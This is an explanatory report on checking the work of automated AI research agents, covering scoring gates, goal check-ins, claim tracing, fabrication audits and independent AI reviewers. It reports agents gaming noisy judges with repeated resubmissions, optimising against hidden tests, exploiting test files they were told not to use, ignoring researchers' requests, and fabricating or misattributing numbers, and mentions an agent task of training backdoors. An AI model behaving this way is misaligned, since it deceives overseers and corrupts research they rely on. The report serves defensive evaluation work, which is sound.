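A team doesn't need to detect the most common kind of cheating if it removes the reward for it. If the leaderboard averaged all the runs of a method, an agent would gain nothing by rerunning the method in the hope of a better score.

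Even without cheating, the highest score on a leaderboard is partly luck, as the best of 40 useless sycophancy runs showed. Chen and colleagues note that each winning score in their comparison with human ideas is the best of roughly 150, so it is biased upward. They also say they used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, which made it a validation set for that choice. For an independent test they used Petri, a tool in which one model holds difficult conversations with another and a judge rates the worst behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison.

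The gate for general capability could catch only large drops in score. It rejected a method only if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. For one of the tests, the researchers used 200 questions from IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. At a score of 75%, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so the two overlap until the score has fallen by about 12 points. The report estimates that the smallest drop the gate would catch is roughly 11 to 13 points.

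IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. Chance is unlikely to explain ten drops out of ten, and directly testing the difference between the two scores could have detected a drop of about 8.5 points with the same number of questions. Anthropic's short account still says that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is more careful, dropping "Reliably" from the title and saying that the methods *largely* preserved general capability.

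Another gate in the same study shows how much a well-chosen gate can matter. In a week-long run on a larger model, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, and a gate rejected any model that had become more likely to refuse harmless requests. The best model to pass scored 21.6. The highest-scoring model reached 48.0, but partly by refusing more. Of the 73 models the gates rejected, 69 failed the refusal check. Without that check, the team would have chosen a model that looked safer but was worse to use.

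The winning model only just passed, with the end of its confidence interval touching the limit. We would expect this when agents make hundreds of attempts against a fixed limit. Some models that are slightly over it will pass by luck, and they will tend to have high scores. A team should therefore retest the winner on fresh questions for every gate, as well as for the main score.

The study ended with a preliminary trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But in this trial the agents were optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test and the 65% is probably too high.

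### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The Anthropic studies concentrate on the agents' best methods. In 2026, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an organisation that works on AI safety, looked more closely at what agents did between their first and last submissions. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted findings, a hidden test scored every submission, and a leaderboard showed the results. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

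The team mainly used *check-ins*. Partway through a run, the researchers copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve, while the original kept working. A judge model then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched the researcher's purpose, from 0 (focused only on the measurement) to 100 (focused only on the intended outcome).

In the first case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of related concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well and that every agent had focused on useful work. The check-ins showed three problems that the researcher hadn't noticed, though none of them ruined the run. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had submitted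 more than ten near-duplicates in a row because it thought the hidden score was mostly noise.

In the second case, the agents had to train a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, into a model so that it would survive later training. Their methods reached the top of the scale almost immediately, so the score could no longer be used to distinguish good methods from better ones. The agents then invented harder tests and improved their methods against those. The team considers this by far its most successful run, and a repeat with one fewer agent went similarly.

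The team thinks the agents were free to pursue the purpose behind the score because they couldn't raise it any further. That is plausible, but the evidence is one task run twice, and this task may have been easier to test in useful ways. A team that deliberately used a saturated score would also lose its independent measure of success, because the agents would write the tests they then passed. Someone else would have to check the final method on tests the agents hadn't written. That was harder than usual in this run because the agents' descriptions of their work became increasingly difficult to understand.

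The third task was the most open-ended. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and a language model scored the post. The text barely changed over about 150 submissions, because the agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same post in the hope of a higher score. When the researchers intervened to ask for better science, the agents mostly kept following their original instruction to maximise the score. A repeat with a different model, more time and no intervention had the same problem. The researchers note that fixing the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

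This time the researcher made the opposite mistake and dismissed the whole repeat, although the check-ins showed periods of real work. One agent restarted with an empty memory, stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from a research forum. It went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

Check-ins evidently catch things that a researcher misses, but an agent's answer about its own goals is weak evidence, because it can be false and the question itself may prompt a more acceptable answer. As with written reasoning, an admission is stronger evidence than a reassuring answer. The team can also check behaviour without asking the agent. For example, the ledger would show ten near-identical submissions in a row, whatever the agent said about them.

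In the third case, a separate scorer didn't help because the score didn't measure what the researchers wanted. Much alignment research has the same problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on such tasks, even agents that aren't attempting sabotage are likely to produce convincing research with systematic errors that nobody detects. Anthropic picked problems with clear measures for both of its studies, so their results provide little evidence about tasks that lack such measures.

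### Gates that ask for evidence

A gate can also stop an agent from claiming a result without evidence that it did the work. Ruiying Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, built a system with two gates. Before a task starts, an approval gate checks that the plan specifies which run, files and measurements would count as proof of success. Afterwards, a verification gate looks in the experiment tracker for a finished run with those files and, if the plan requires it, checks that the measurements fall within the stated range.

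Chen tried three versions on eight small machine-learning tasks, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| System | Outcome on eight tasks |
| --- | --- |
| No gates, only instructions to reflect and criticise | Eight claimed successes, none verified |
| Verification gate only | Two failed verification |
| Both gates | Seven verified, one blocked before it started |

Saving evidence in the tracker was optional in the first row's version and compulsory in the others, so an unverified claim in that row may mean that the agent did the work but didn't log it. The missing evidence is still a good reason to reject the claim, but it doesn't show that all eight were false.

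The paper also counts the two failures in the second row as false claims, although the verification gate had caught both. In one case, the agent had promised eight measurements and logged only five. In the other, the plan contained a placeholder instead of a run ID, and the agent forgot to save its output. The approval gate would have caught these problems before any computation ran, so its main benefit here was to save time.

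The two gates added about 8% to the running time. An agent that fails to save a file in one run may save it in the next, which weakens Chen's argument that one run of each task is enough because evidence either exists or doesn't. The paper's tables are also inconsistent on whether the middle system verified five tasks or six. The trial does support a low-overhead rule that would stop an agent from reporting 63.2 for a run that crashed. The rule would not catch a flawed marking program, because the run, the file and the number would all exist.

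### Gates without a fixed workflow

Gates seem to conflict with one of the April findings. Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing an idea, planning it, writing the code, testing it and training in full. Without that requirement, the agents often started with a quick experiment that used little compute and trained a full model only if the idea held up. The fixed sequence made them start full training too early.

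The researchers drew this lesson from development runs and did not test it at full scale. It also concerns workflows, which tell the agent what to do next, whereas a gate applies only when the agent asks for something, such as an official score. An agent can spend a day on rough experiments in any order, as long as it submits approved code at the end. The August agents had to pass several gates on every attempt and still improved all ten behaviours, although nobody ran the same study without gates to find out how the gates affected progress.

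Restricting which methods agents may use can make their results much worse. In the August study, agents with a free choice of training method closed 26.4% of the sycophancy gap. When the researchers allowed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, agents closed only 4.5%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a team should place its controls on the data and the scoring and leave the choice of method open.

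The leaderboard involves a harder trade-off. At Arcadia, competition for first place seems to have drawn agents away from useful work. But when the August researchers removed the shared forum and leaderboard, the sycophancy result fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, which may mean agents benefit from seeing one another's findings. Repeated runs varied by more than that, so the drop could be due to chance. A team could try sharing the findings without the rankings.

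### Dividing the work in the sycophancy project

For the invented project, the duties could be divided like this.

| Who | What they do | What they can't see or change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimenting agents | Develop methods and test them freely on practice questions | The official questions, marking program and ledger |
| Code reviewer | Compares the code with the frozen plan and approves that exact version | The method's scores |
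| Scoring service | Loads the trained model, asks the questions and writes the score to the ledger | The training code and the approval |
| Research team | Sets the measures and gates in advance, and decides when to use the final test | Past ledger entries |

The reviewer shouldn't see the scores because it is tempting to approve a questionable change that has produced a good result.

The scoring service needs two sets of hidden questions. During the search, the agents get scores from the first set, rounded to the nearest whole point. Since scores vary by 1.5 points between seeds, rounding loses little useful information and gives the agents less reason to pursue tiny gains that come from luck. The second set is for the five confirmation runs, and the agents see no scores from it until they finish working. *Compiled Agency* (2026), a study of agents that develop game-playing programs, similarly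 ended by freezing versions of the programs and scoring them again on hidden exams. Its findings fit the theory that a hidden test becomes less reliable the more often a developer uses it to choose between versions.

The project's test rewards stubbornness, so the project also needs a gate against it. The team could add questions on which the model's first answer is wrong and the user corrects it, then reject any method that makes the model much less likely to accept the correction. If the baseline accepts 80% of these corrections, a gate with 200 questions and the August study's overlap rule would let through a drop of up to about 11 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,000 questions.

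## Tracing each reported number to its run

Even if a separate scorer records the right score in the ledger, the agent writing the report can still get the number wrong. *Claim verification* means checking each statement in a report against the evidence that should support it. A checker can apply four tests to a number such as 63.2, listed here from easiest to hardest to pass.

| Test | What must be true of the 63.2 | How it could pass and still mislead |
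| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | It appears somewhere in the project's files | It belongs to configuration 17, but the report describes configuration 23 |
| Source | It comes from the run that the report names | An agent changed the code before the run without committing the change, so the recorded code gives 60.8 |
| Re-run | The recorded code, data and seed give it again | The marking program passes a reply that contains the right answer and then takes it back |
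| Reimplementation | Someone who writes new code from the description gets about the same score | The test rewards a model that never changes its mind |

Researchers often call a re-run *reproduction* and a reimplementation *replication*, although some fields reverse the terms. A re-run with the original seed tests whether the record is right, while re-runs with new seeds test whether the method works. Configuration 17 failed the second test when its five new runs averaged 60.1.

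A re-run can reproduce a number that still fails the easier source test, which checks whether the number came from the run the report describes. If the report describes configuration 23 but takes its figure of 63.2 from configuration 17, re-running the script for configuration 17 will produce 63.2 again. A team that re-runs the script therefore still needs the source test.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

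The presence test misses most of the errors that agents make. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions that research agents produced for *Into the Unknown*. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 real claims, 158 were traceable, 47 matched only a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source in the files.

So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were real numbers in the wrong place. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that an automatic checker had approved, and adjusting for this lowers the share to 81%. These are some of the mistakes:

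| In the paper | In the agent's files |
| --- | --- |
| The new method's fidelity is 0.9992 | 0.9992 is the baseline's fidelity |
| The error is 0.045 | 0.045 is a standard deviation from another run |
| An average over three seeds | The result for one seed |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |

Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier publications, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so the missing numbers aren't necessarily made up.

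A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% of the unsupported claims in one part of the sample and 95% in the other. The files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears in them. When the researchers altered the reported values slightly, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

Two members of the research team labelled the claims. They agreed on 45 of the 48 claims they both labelled, after the first labeller had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. When the first labeller relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, five changed, all towards "wrong source". The true share of misattributed numbers may therefore be somewhat higher.

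### Using context and decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a checker that automates the source test. It uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files. For each number, it works like this:

1. It collects the words around the number. In running text it takes 160 characters, and in a table it takes the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It finds the entries in the agent's result files that round to the same value, leaving out large blocks of raw data.
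3. It scores how well the words attached to each entry, such as its name and file path, match the words around the number.
4. It repeats the search for ten *decoys*, which are nearby values that the paper doesn't report in that place. For 63.2 they would run from 62.2 to 64.2 in steps of 0.2, leaving out 63.2 itself.

The checker certifies the number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats the best match for every decoy. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set attached to the entry, the score is

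score = (words in both C and E) / √(words in C or E × words in C)

Suppose the sentence about the 63.2 has nine relevant words, and the right entry has four, three of which are also in the sentence. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. If a timing log also contains 63.2 but shares only one of its four words with the sentence, it scores 1/√(12 × 9), or 0.10, which is too low.

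One paper reported a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits. The checker found an entry named for that quantity, scored the match 0.38 and certified the number. Another sentence gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker rightly did not certify the result.

The word score guards against misattribution, and adding it raised the traceable share of accepted claims from 77% to 92%. The decoys guard against coincidence. Without them, the checker would have certified 18.9% of values known to be wrong, instead of 1.3%.

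Overall, the checker certified 85 of the labelled claims, and 78 of those were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). But it certified only about 23% of all claims. It also skips whole numbers, so it can't catch a paper that reports ten seeds when the agent ran nine, which is one of the faults the original judge found.

A language model accepts more claims than the program does. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human labellers, and it recognised 95% of the traceable claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among claims not used to tune the program, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were traceable. A team can therefore use the program to certify what it can, a language model to sort the rest, and a person to check whatever remains doubtful.

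### Why "not verified" does not mean false

Most of the claims that the checker did not certify were sound, so treating an uncertified claim as false would have been wrong more often than not. In the part of the sample held back for the final test, 19 of 31 uncertified claims were traceable, and in the other part 61 of 95 were.

The researchers examined 37 traceable claims that the checker had missed. For 18 of them, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a generic name. Another 13 fell just short of the threshold, typically because one sentence reported several numbers. For the remaining six, neighbouring values matched equally well. These failures could all easily happen in the sycophancy project if the results file has 40 entries called "score". Names such as "configuration 17, seed 1, percentage kept" would make the right entry easier to find.

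The certified share is also a poor way to rank agents. The checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker recognised about half of the traceable claims whichever agent wrote them. But if the checker had recognised only half of Astra's traceable numbers, it could not have certified 76% of all Astra's numbers. It must have recognised a larger share of Astra's, so part of the gap probably reflects how clearly each agent labelled its results.

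A check can also fail because files are missing, which doesn't show that the claim is false. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out to audit 188 projects by an automated research system but had to exclude 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In one of the remaining projects, the report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but their auditing tool could obtain only 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so the tool marked the claim "blocked" instead of "mismatched". Any team checking agents' work should keep this distinction.

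### What a second judge changed

The verdict on a whole paper depends heavily on which model grades it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and criteria that GPT-6 Astra had used. Opus passed 12 papers, including seven that Astra had failed. Astra had passed six, one of which Opus failed.

Opus was more lenient than Astra, especially towards Anthropic's own agents. The share of criteria it marked as failed was 8.6 percentage points lower than Astra's for Anthropic's agents, 2.2 points lower for OpenAI's and 3.8 points lower for the open-weight ones. This pattern is consistent with favouritism, but chance could explain differences of this size in 30 papers. The two judges also used different software and had different access to files.

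Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that the disagreements reflect different judgements and not random variation, because Opus was very consistent on submissions it graded more than once. But it graded only four submissions more than once, and in the larger test reported in *Into the Unknown*, Opus's four verdicts on a paper agreed only 69% of the time. Nobody has settled which judge was right about the disputed papers, so a pass rate means little without the name of the judge.

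A judge may also check very few numbers. The original judge had, on average, about 2.4 criteria per submission for tracing numbers, so it probably focused on the headline results. This may be why it rated the papers by Claude Opus 5.5 highly even though the checker could certify only 14% of their numbers.

### Running the code again

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe a tool in which a coding agent extracts every numerical result and figure label from a paper. The agent then looks for contradictions in the code and logs, and runs the experiment if reading them isn't enough to judge a claim. Each claim gets one of six verdicts. The researchers applied the tool to 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers.

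| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified | The code, logs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence (two verdicts) | The tool can't decide | 28.8% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code does something other than what the paper describes | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The logs or a new run give a different number | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |

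The last three rows add up to the paper's headline figure of 21.2% of claims fabricated. The paper uses "fabricated" broadly, to cover a wrongly coded formula as well as an invented score. Counting only the claims for which the agent used hard-coded, simulated or mock values gives about 8%.

Six researchers checked the 144 claims that the tool had flagged as fabricated in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't look for fabrications that this version of the tool, which used Claude Code, had missed. But a version that used OpenAI's Codex flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, the Claude Code version missed well over 100 real problems, so 21.2% is probably too low for these papers.

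Of the 206 claims with mismatched results, 86% contradicted logs or other files that the agent had saved, and the tool found only 10% by running the code. A team should therefore compare the report with the agent's saved files before spending money on new runs.

Running the code also can't replace reading it. Among the 96 projects that Shen and colleagues could audit, 33 reproduced their reported results, but in eight of those the code didn't match the claims. One report credited an improvement to one method of adding features to the data, but the code used another. Someone who only re-ran the code would have confirmed the number and credited the wrong method.

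Their tool's reading stage caught seven of those eight cases. Judging from the accuracy figures, it flagged 39 of the 96 projects, but 16 of those were false alarms, so a person still has to check what it flags.

### Writing the code again from the description

A reimplementation is independent only if whoever does it hasn't seen the original code or results. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) shows how to arrange this for social-science studies. Agents received a description of the method, the original data and empty tables to fill in. The researchers barred them from the original code and paper, and inspected suspicious runs for leaks. They also checked whether any statistic had been typed into a program rather than calculated.

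A reimplementation can reveal choices that the report left out. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) evaluated studies in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. One agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, but a second agent that repeated the experiment without access to the report got 0.72. The first agent had used only a subset of the examples and hadn't explained why. The new result was better, but the discrepancy still exposed a problem with the method.

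Failing to get the same number is weaker evidence. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% of papers without trained models, and 15% of papers without code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents may do much better.

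In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but its result fell outside the permitted range. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to mistakes by the agent, random variation in training or differences in hardware. If a reimplementation of the sycophancy method scores 60.4, the original claim is in doubt, but the score may instead be due to an error in the new code.

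Checking each rebuilt part against a number in the paper makes such a failure easier to interpret. Successful agents in RECLAIM did this before using much compute on that part, and skipping it was the most common process failure. The sycophancy team could first confirm that the new code gives the baseline a score near 60.0.

The reproducing agent's own verdict needs checking too. The auditor confirmed 10 of the 43 successes one agent claimed, and credited another agent with 27 when it had claimed 19. The system in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) counts a result as matched only when the agent has saved all the required evidence and the result passes external checks.

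### Recording the evidence while the work is done

All these methods start with a finished paper and try to work out where its numbers came from. Google's research system ScientistOne tracks the source of each number from the beginning. The system, described in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), is built around a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, which requires every claim to be traceable to a recorded source. Numbers must trace back to logged outputs, method descriptions to code, citations to real publications, and conclusions to the claims that support them.

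ScientistOne first writes an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag identifying its source, such as a line in a log. A program checks that each tagged source exists and that the main score matches the best run. A language model then looks for contradictions and overclaiming, and the system rewrites or removes the claims that fail. After turning the outline into a paper, the system checks each claim again, because rewording can introduce new errors.

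Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research systems on five computing problems, with three papers per system for each problem. They re-ran the submitted solutions for four problems and had language models compare the papers with the code for all five.

| System | Reported score confirmed | Method matches code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
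| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted solution had scored 22.79. The higher number came from a side experiment run with part of the method removed. That number would have passed a presence test, because a run did produce it. Four of the system's seven failures were like this, because the component that wrote the paper received scores from every stage of the project.

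The audit's results warrant some caution because Google designed both the audit and ScientistOne. AI Scientist-v2 was also poorly suited to the tasks, which lowered its score for matching the code. Even ScientistOne wrote one paper that described a search guided by a language model, although the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one.

ScientistOne's internal check traced 627 of 639 numbers to the log, but it allowed a difference of 5%. That tolerance would be far too loose for the sycophancy project. The 60.9 that configuration 17 scored with a new seed would count as a match for 63.2, and most of the claimed gain would fall within the tolerance. A number copied from a log should match exactly after rounding. Only a re-run needs an allowance for noise, and the team should base it on how much repeated runs vary.

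Recording evidence at the source means it exists when someone wants it. Checking afterwards left 28.8% of claims undecided in the FabScore study and ruled out almost half of Shen and colleagues' projects. But telling agents to keep their numbers traceable isn't enough. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had that rule, and 85 of their 135 submissions still contradicted the recorded evidence.

Stopping agents from typing results at all is safer. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) requires the research agent to supply a single command that regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. The sycophancy report could likewise refer to entry 19 of the ledger, and a program would insert the score, configuration and seed together. If the agent chose the wrong entry, the wrong configuration would appear beside the score, where a reader could notice it.

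A separate check afterwards is still useful, because a system that keeps its own evidence can misread it. When claims are already linked to their sources, as in the event records that Yin and colleagues propose, the checker no longer has to guess which of 24 identical values the author meant.

### Traceable numbers from unsound experiments

If the training conversations include some of the final test questions, the 63.2 can pass all four tests, because even newly written code will give a similar score when it uses the same conversations. It would still be a poor guide to how the model behaves on questions it hasn't seen.

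The tests also don't show that 63.2 was the best of 40 attempts, which requires a run ledger. Nor do they show that the score rewards stubbornness, which requires someone to think about what the questions measure. For this reason, Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe their checker as certifying "provenance, not correctness".

### Which claims to re-run when compute is short

Tracing costs so little that a team can do it for every number. For re-runs, a sensible rule is to start with the claims for which

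(chance that the claim is wrong × harm from acting on it) / cost of the re-run

is largest. Nobody will know these quantities precisely, but rough guesses are enough to put the claims in order. If an error wouldn't change any decision, the claim can wait, however doubtful it looks. A claim deserves priority if it rests on the winner of a large search, on a gain not much larger than the noise, or on code that nobody has reviewed.

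The team can save more by starting at the end of the experiment. Marking the saved answers again takes minutes and would reveal a changed marking program. Asking the saved model the questions again takes a little longer. If the team then needs to train anything, it should use the cheapest setup that still tests the claim, which is how Salunkhe and colleagues chose their targets.

In the sycophancy report, the first finding to re-test is that the new method raises the score to 63.2, because the team will train its next model based on it. If compute allows only three training runs, all three should use configuration 17 with new seeds, provided the baseline's average of 60.0 is already well established with the same code. Three runs would usually be enough to distinguish a gain of 3.2 points from no gain.

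The team should also trace a few numbers by hand, choosing them at random after the agents have finished so that the agents can't predict which ones will be checked. Even if 20 such numbers are all right, as many as 14% of the numbers in a long report could still be wrong.

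## Independent review by AI and by people

A program can trace the 63.2 to its run, but a reviewer has to read the work to judge whether the test questions measure sycophancy and whether the agents' conclusion follows from the scores. Any single reviewer will miss some faults, so teams often add a second. How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether both miss the same faults.

### What makes a reviewer independent

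A reviewer is independent if whatever misled the experimenter is unlikely to mislead the reviewer. A copy of the research agent's model learned from the same data, so it tends to find the same mistakes plausible. A reviewer that reads only the agent's summary will inherit any error in it, so it also needs the ledger, code and logs. It should have no stake in the 63.2 score, unlike an agent competing on the leaderboard or a researcher whose next paper depends on that score. DiscoveryAgent's audit agents, for example, took no part in the research and worked from its full records.

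Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the faults in an experiment. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss the same faults, 20% still get through and the second review adds nothing. In general,

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With r = 0.5, the pair misses 12%, three times as much as two independent reviewers would.

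Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this. In the third column of the table below, 10% of the faults are invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the rest, so a single reviewer still misses 20% of all faults.

| Reviewers | Missed by all, no shared blind spots | Missed by all, half of each reviewer's misses shared | Missed by all, identical blind spots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
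| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

A weaker second reviewer whose blind spots differ from the first reviewer's can therefore be more useful than a strong one with the same blind spots. If the second reviewer independently misses 40% of faults, the pair would miss 8%, compared with 11.1% in the table.

The team can estimate how often two reviewers miss the same faults by planting 50 faults in copies of old experiments. If each reviewer misses ten and their errors are independent, about two faults should escape both. If seven escape both, the team needs a different second reviewer. The test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

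Estimating the total number of real faults from the overlap between reviewers is riskier. A common method multiplies the number of faults each reviewer found and divides by the number they both found. Suppose an experiment has 20 faults, two of which neither reviewer can detect. If each reviewer finds 16, with about 14 in common, the estimate is about 18, because the method can't count faults that neither can detect.

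### Two auditors from different companies

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) used two AI reviewers to audit whole trajectories. The team first listed 14 types of research integrity violation, covering the choice of idea, the literature review, the experiments and the writing. These include invented citations, misrepresented sources, exploited test cases, gamed evaluators, inflated contributions and misleading reports of results. The 17 AI researchers who labelled the test data could extend and correct the list as they worked.

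The audit of a finished trajectory works like this:

1. An analysing agent, running on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, reads the trajectory one segment at a time. It keeps a notebook of the task's goals, limits and results, and answers set questions about each plan, experiment, claim and use of a source.
2. The analyser proposes violations and gives the lines that contain the evidence.
3. A verifying agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, accepts or rejects each proposal and assigns it a type. It also searches the trajectory for violations that the analyser missed.
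4. An ordinary program makes the analyser cover every segment, checks the line references and numbers, and keeps the audit open until the verifier has ruled on every proposal.

The researchers chose models from two companies because a language model tends to favour its own output.

They tested the system on 60 trajectories that the experts had labelled, which averaged almost 800 steps. The system found 83.3% of the violations the experts had marked, and 87.1% of its findings matched an expert's, for an F1 of 85.2%. F1 fell to 72.5% when a match also required the same type of violation.

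The pair did much better than either agent alone. With a smaller verifier, GPT-5.6-Luna, the pair had an F1 of 69.5%, compared with 59.2% for the analyser alone and 35.6% for the verifier alone. In the full system, more than half of the correct findings came from the verifier's search for omissions. A second reviewer should therefore look for new faults as well as check the first reviewer's findings. The study doesn't show how much using different vendors contributed, because every pair in the comparison used models from two vendors.

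Siow and colleagues then audited 300 new trajectories from six agents that each attempted 50 tasks. The agents' models included Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5-mini. The system reported 3,964 violations, an average of 13.2 per trajectory, and found at least one in 299 of the 300 trajectories. Misleading reports and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of the reported violations.

If the system was as accurate here as on the labelled trajectories, about 3,450 of its findings are real and it missed about 700 others, so its total is roughly right. One exaggerated sentence is enough for a trajectory to count as having a violation, so the share of trajectories with a violation (99.7%) doesn't measure harm.

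The researchers had left the test files in the agents' workspace and told the agents not to use them. In tasks based on machine-learning competitions, the auditors found that agents had exploited test cases or gamed evaluators in 88% of trajectories. The sycophancy team shouldn't rely on an instruction to protect its final questions.

### Correcting agents during the run

An audit after the run can only document a violation. Siow and colleagues also built a version in which the analyser reads the trajectory during the run, and a program passes the analyser's findings to the research agent at the next opportunity. When the agent tries to finish, the program keeps the session open until the analyser has read the remaining steps, so the agent can still correct its final report.

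The researchers reran 20 of the tasks with three of the agents and compared the 60 new trajectories with the originals. The mean number of violations at the end of a trajectory fell from 14.9 to 9.4, a 36.8% reduction. Of the 328 violations that disappeared, 198 involved invented citations, misrepresented sources or misleading reports. An agent can often fix these by editing text, which may explain why open-ended projects that require a lot of writing improved the most.

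The true improvement may be smaller than measured, because GLM-5.3 both gave the feedback and proposed violations for the final count. An agent that satisfies this analyser may still have made errors the analyser can't detect. The GPT verifier gives some protection, but a final count by auditors who had no part in the feedback would be more convincing.

To find out why violations persist, the researchers looked at the eight pairs in which the trajectory with feedback ended up with more violations than the original. These trajectories contained 67 violations:

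- The analyser didn't notice 57 of them during the run. It had no verifier to help it, and some faults became clear only from the complete trajectory.
- For seven, time ran out before the feedback reached the agent.
- For three, the agent's repair was incomplete, for example because it corrected only one of several copies of an error.

Eight cases in which feedback failed may not represent the other 52, but they suggest that finding a fault is harder than persuading the agent to correct it. If the sycophancy report claims three seeds and the analyser points out that the log shows only one run, the agent will probably fix the sentence.

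### What the original researchers judged

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that removing misreports doesn't make research good. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each run had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments.

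Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8, with a coordinating agent that delegated work to sub-agents. The researchers had told the coordinator to check the sub-agents' work. The researchers found five cases in the logs where a sub-agent invented or misrepresented results. The coordinator caught all five, and none reached the final papers.

This shows that agents built on the same model can catch one another's errors if they check the evidence. But catching five out of five is consistent with a true catch rate as low as 55%, and the count excludes any misreport that both the coordinator and the researchers missed.

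The human experts still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They praised the literature reviews and found the initial hypotheses reasonable, but thought the data choices were poor and the conclusions too broad. One agent had tried several ways to detect unusual data and failed, then concluded that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. No provenance check would have caught this error, because the agent had actually run the failed experiments.

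The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Two papers is also a very small sample, and newer models may do better. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same weaknesses.

### Bias in automated paper review

Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers assess the drafts. One was a sub-agent that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form, and three were outside reviewing tools. The sub-agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but it mostly gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts firmly rejected. The most lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both research agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

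The AI reviews mentioned many of the experts' main criticisms but buried them among minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents typically added caveats or narrowed a claim instead of running the better experiment they needed. A reviewer of the sycophancy project could help by naming the one fault that would change the conclusion and listing small corrections separately.

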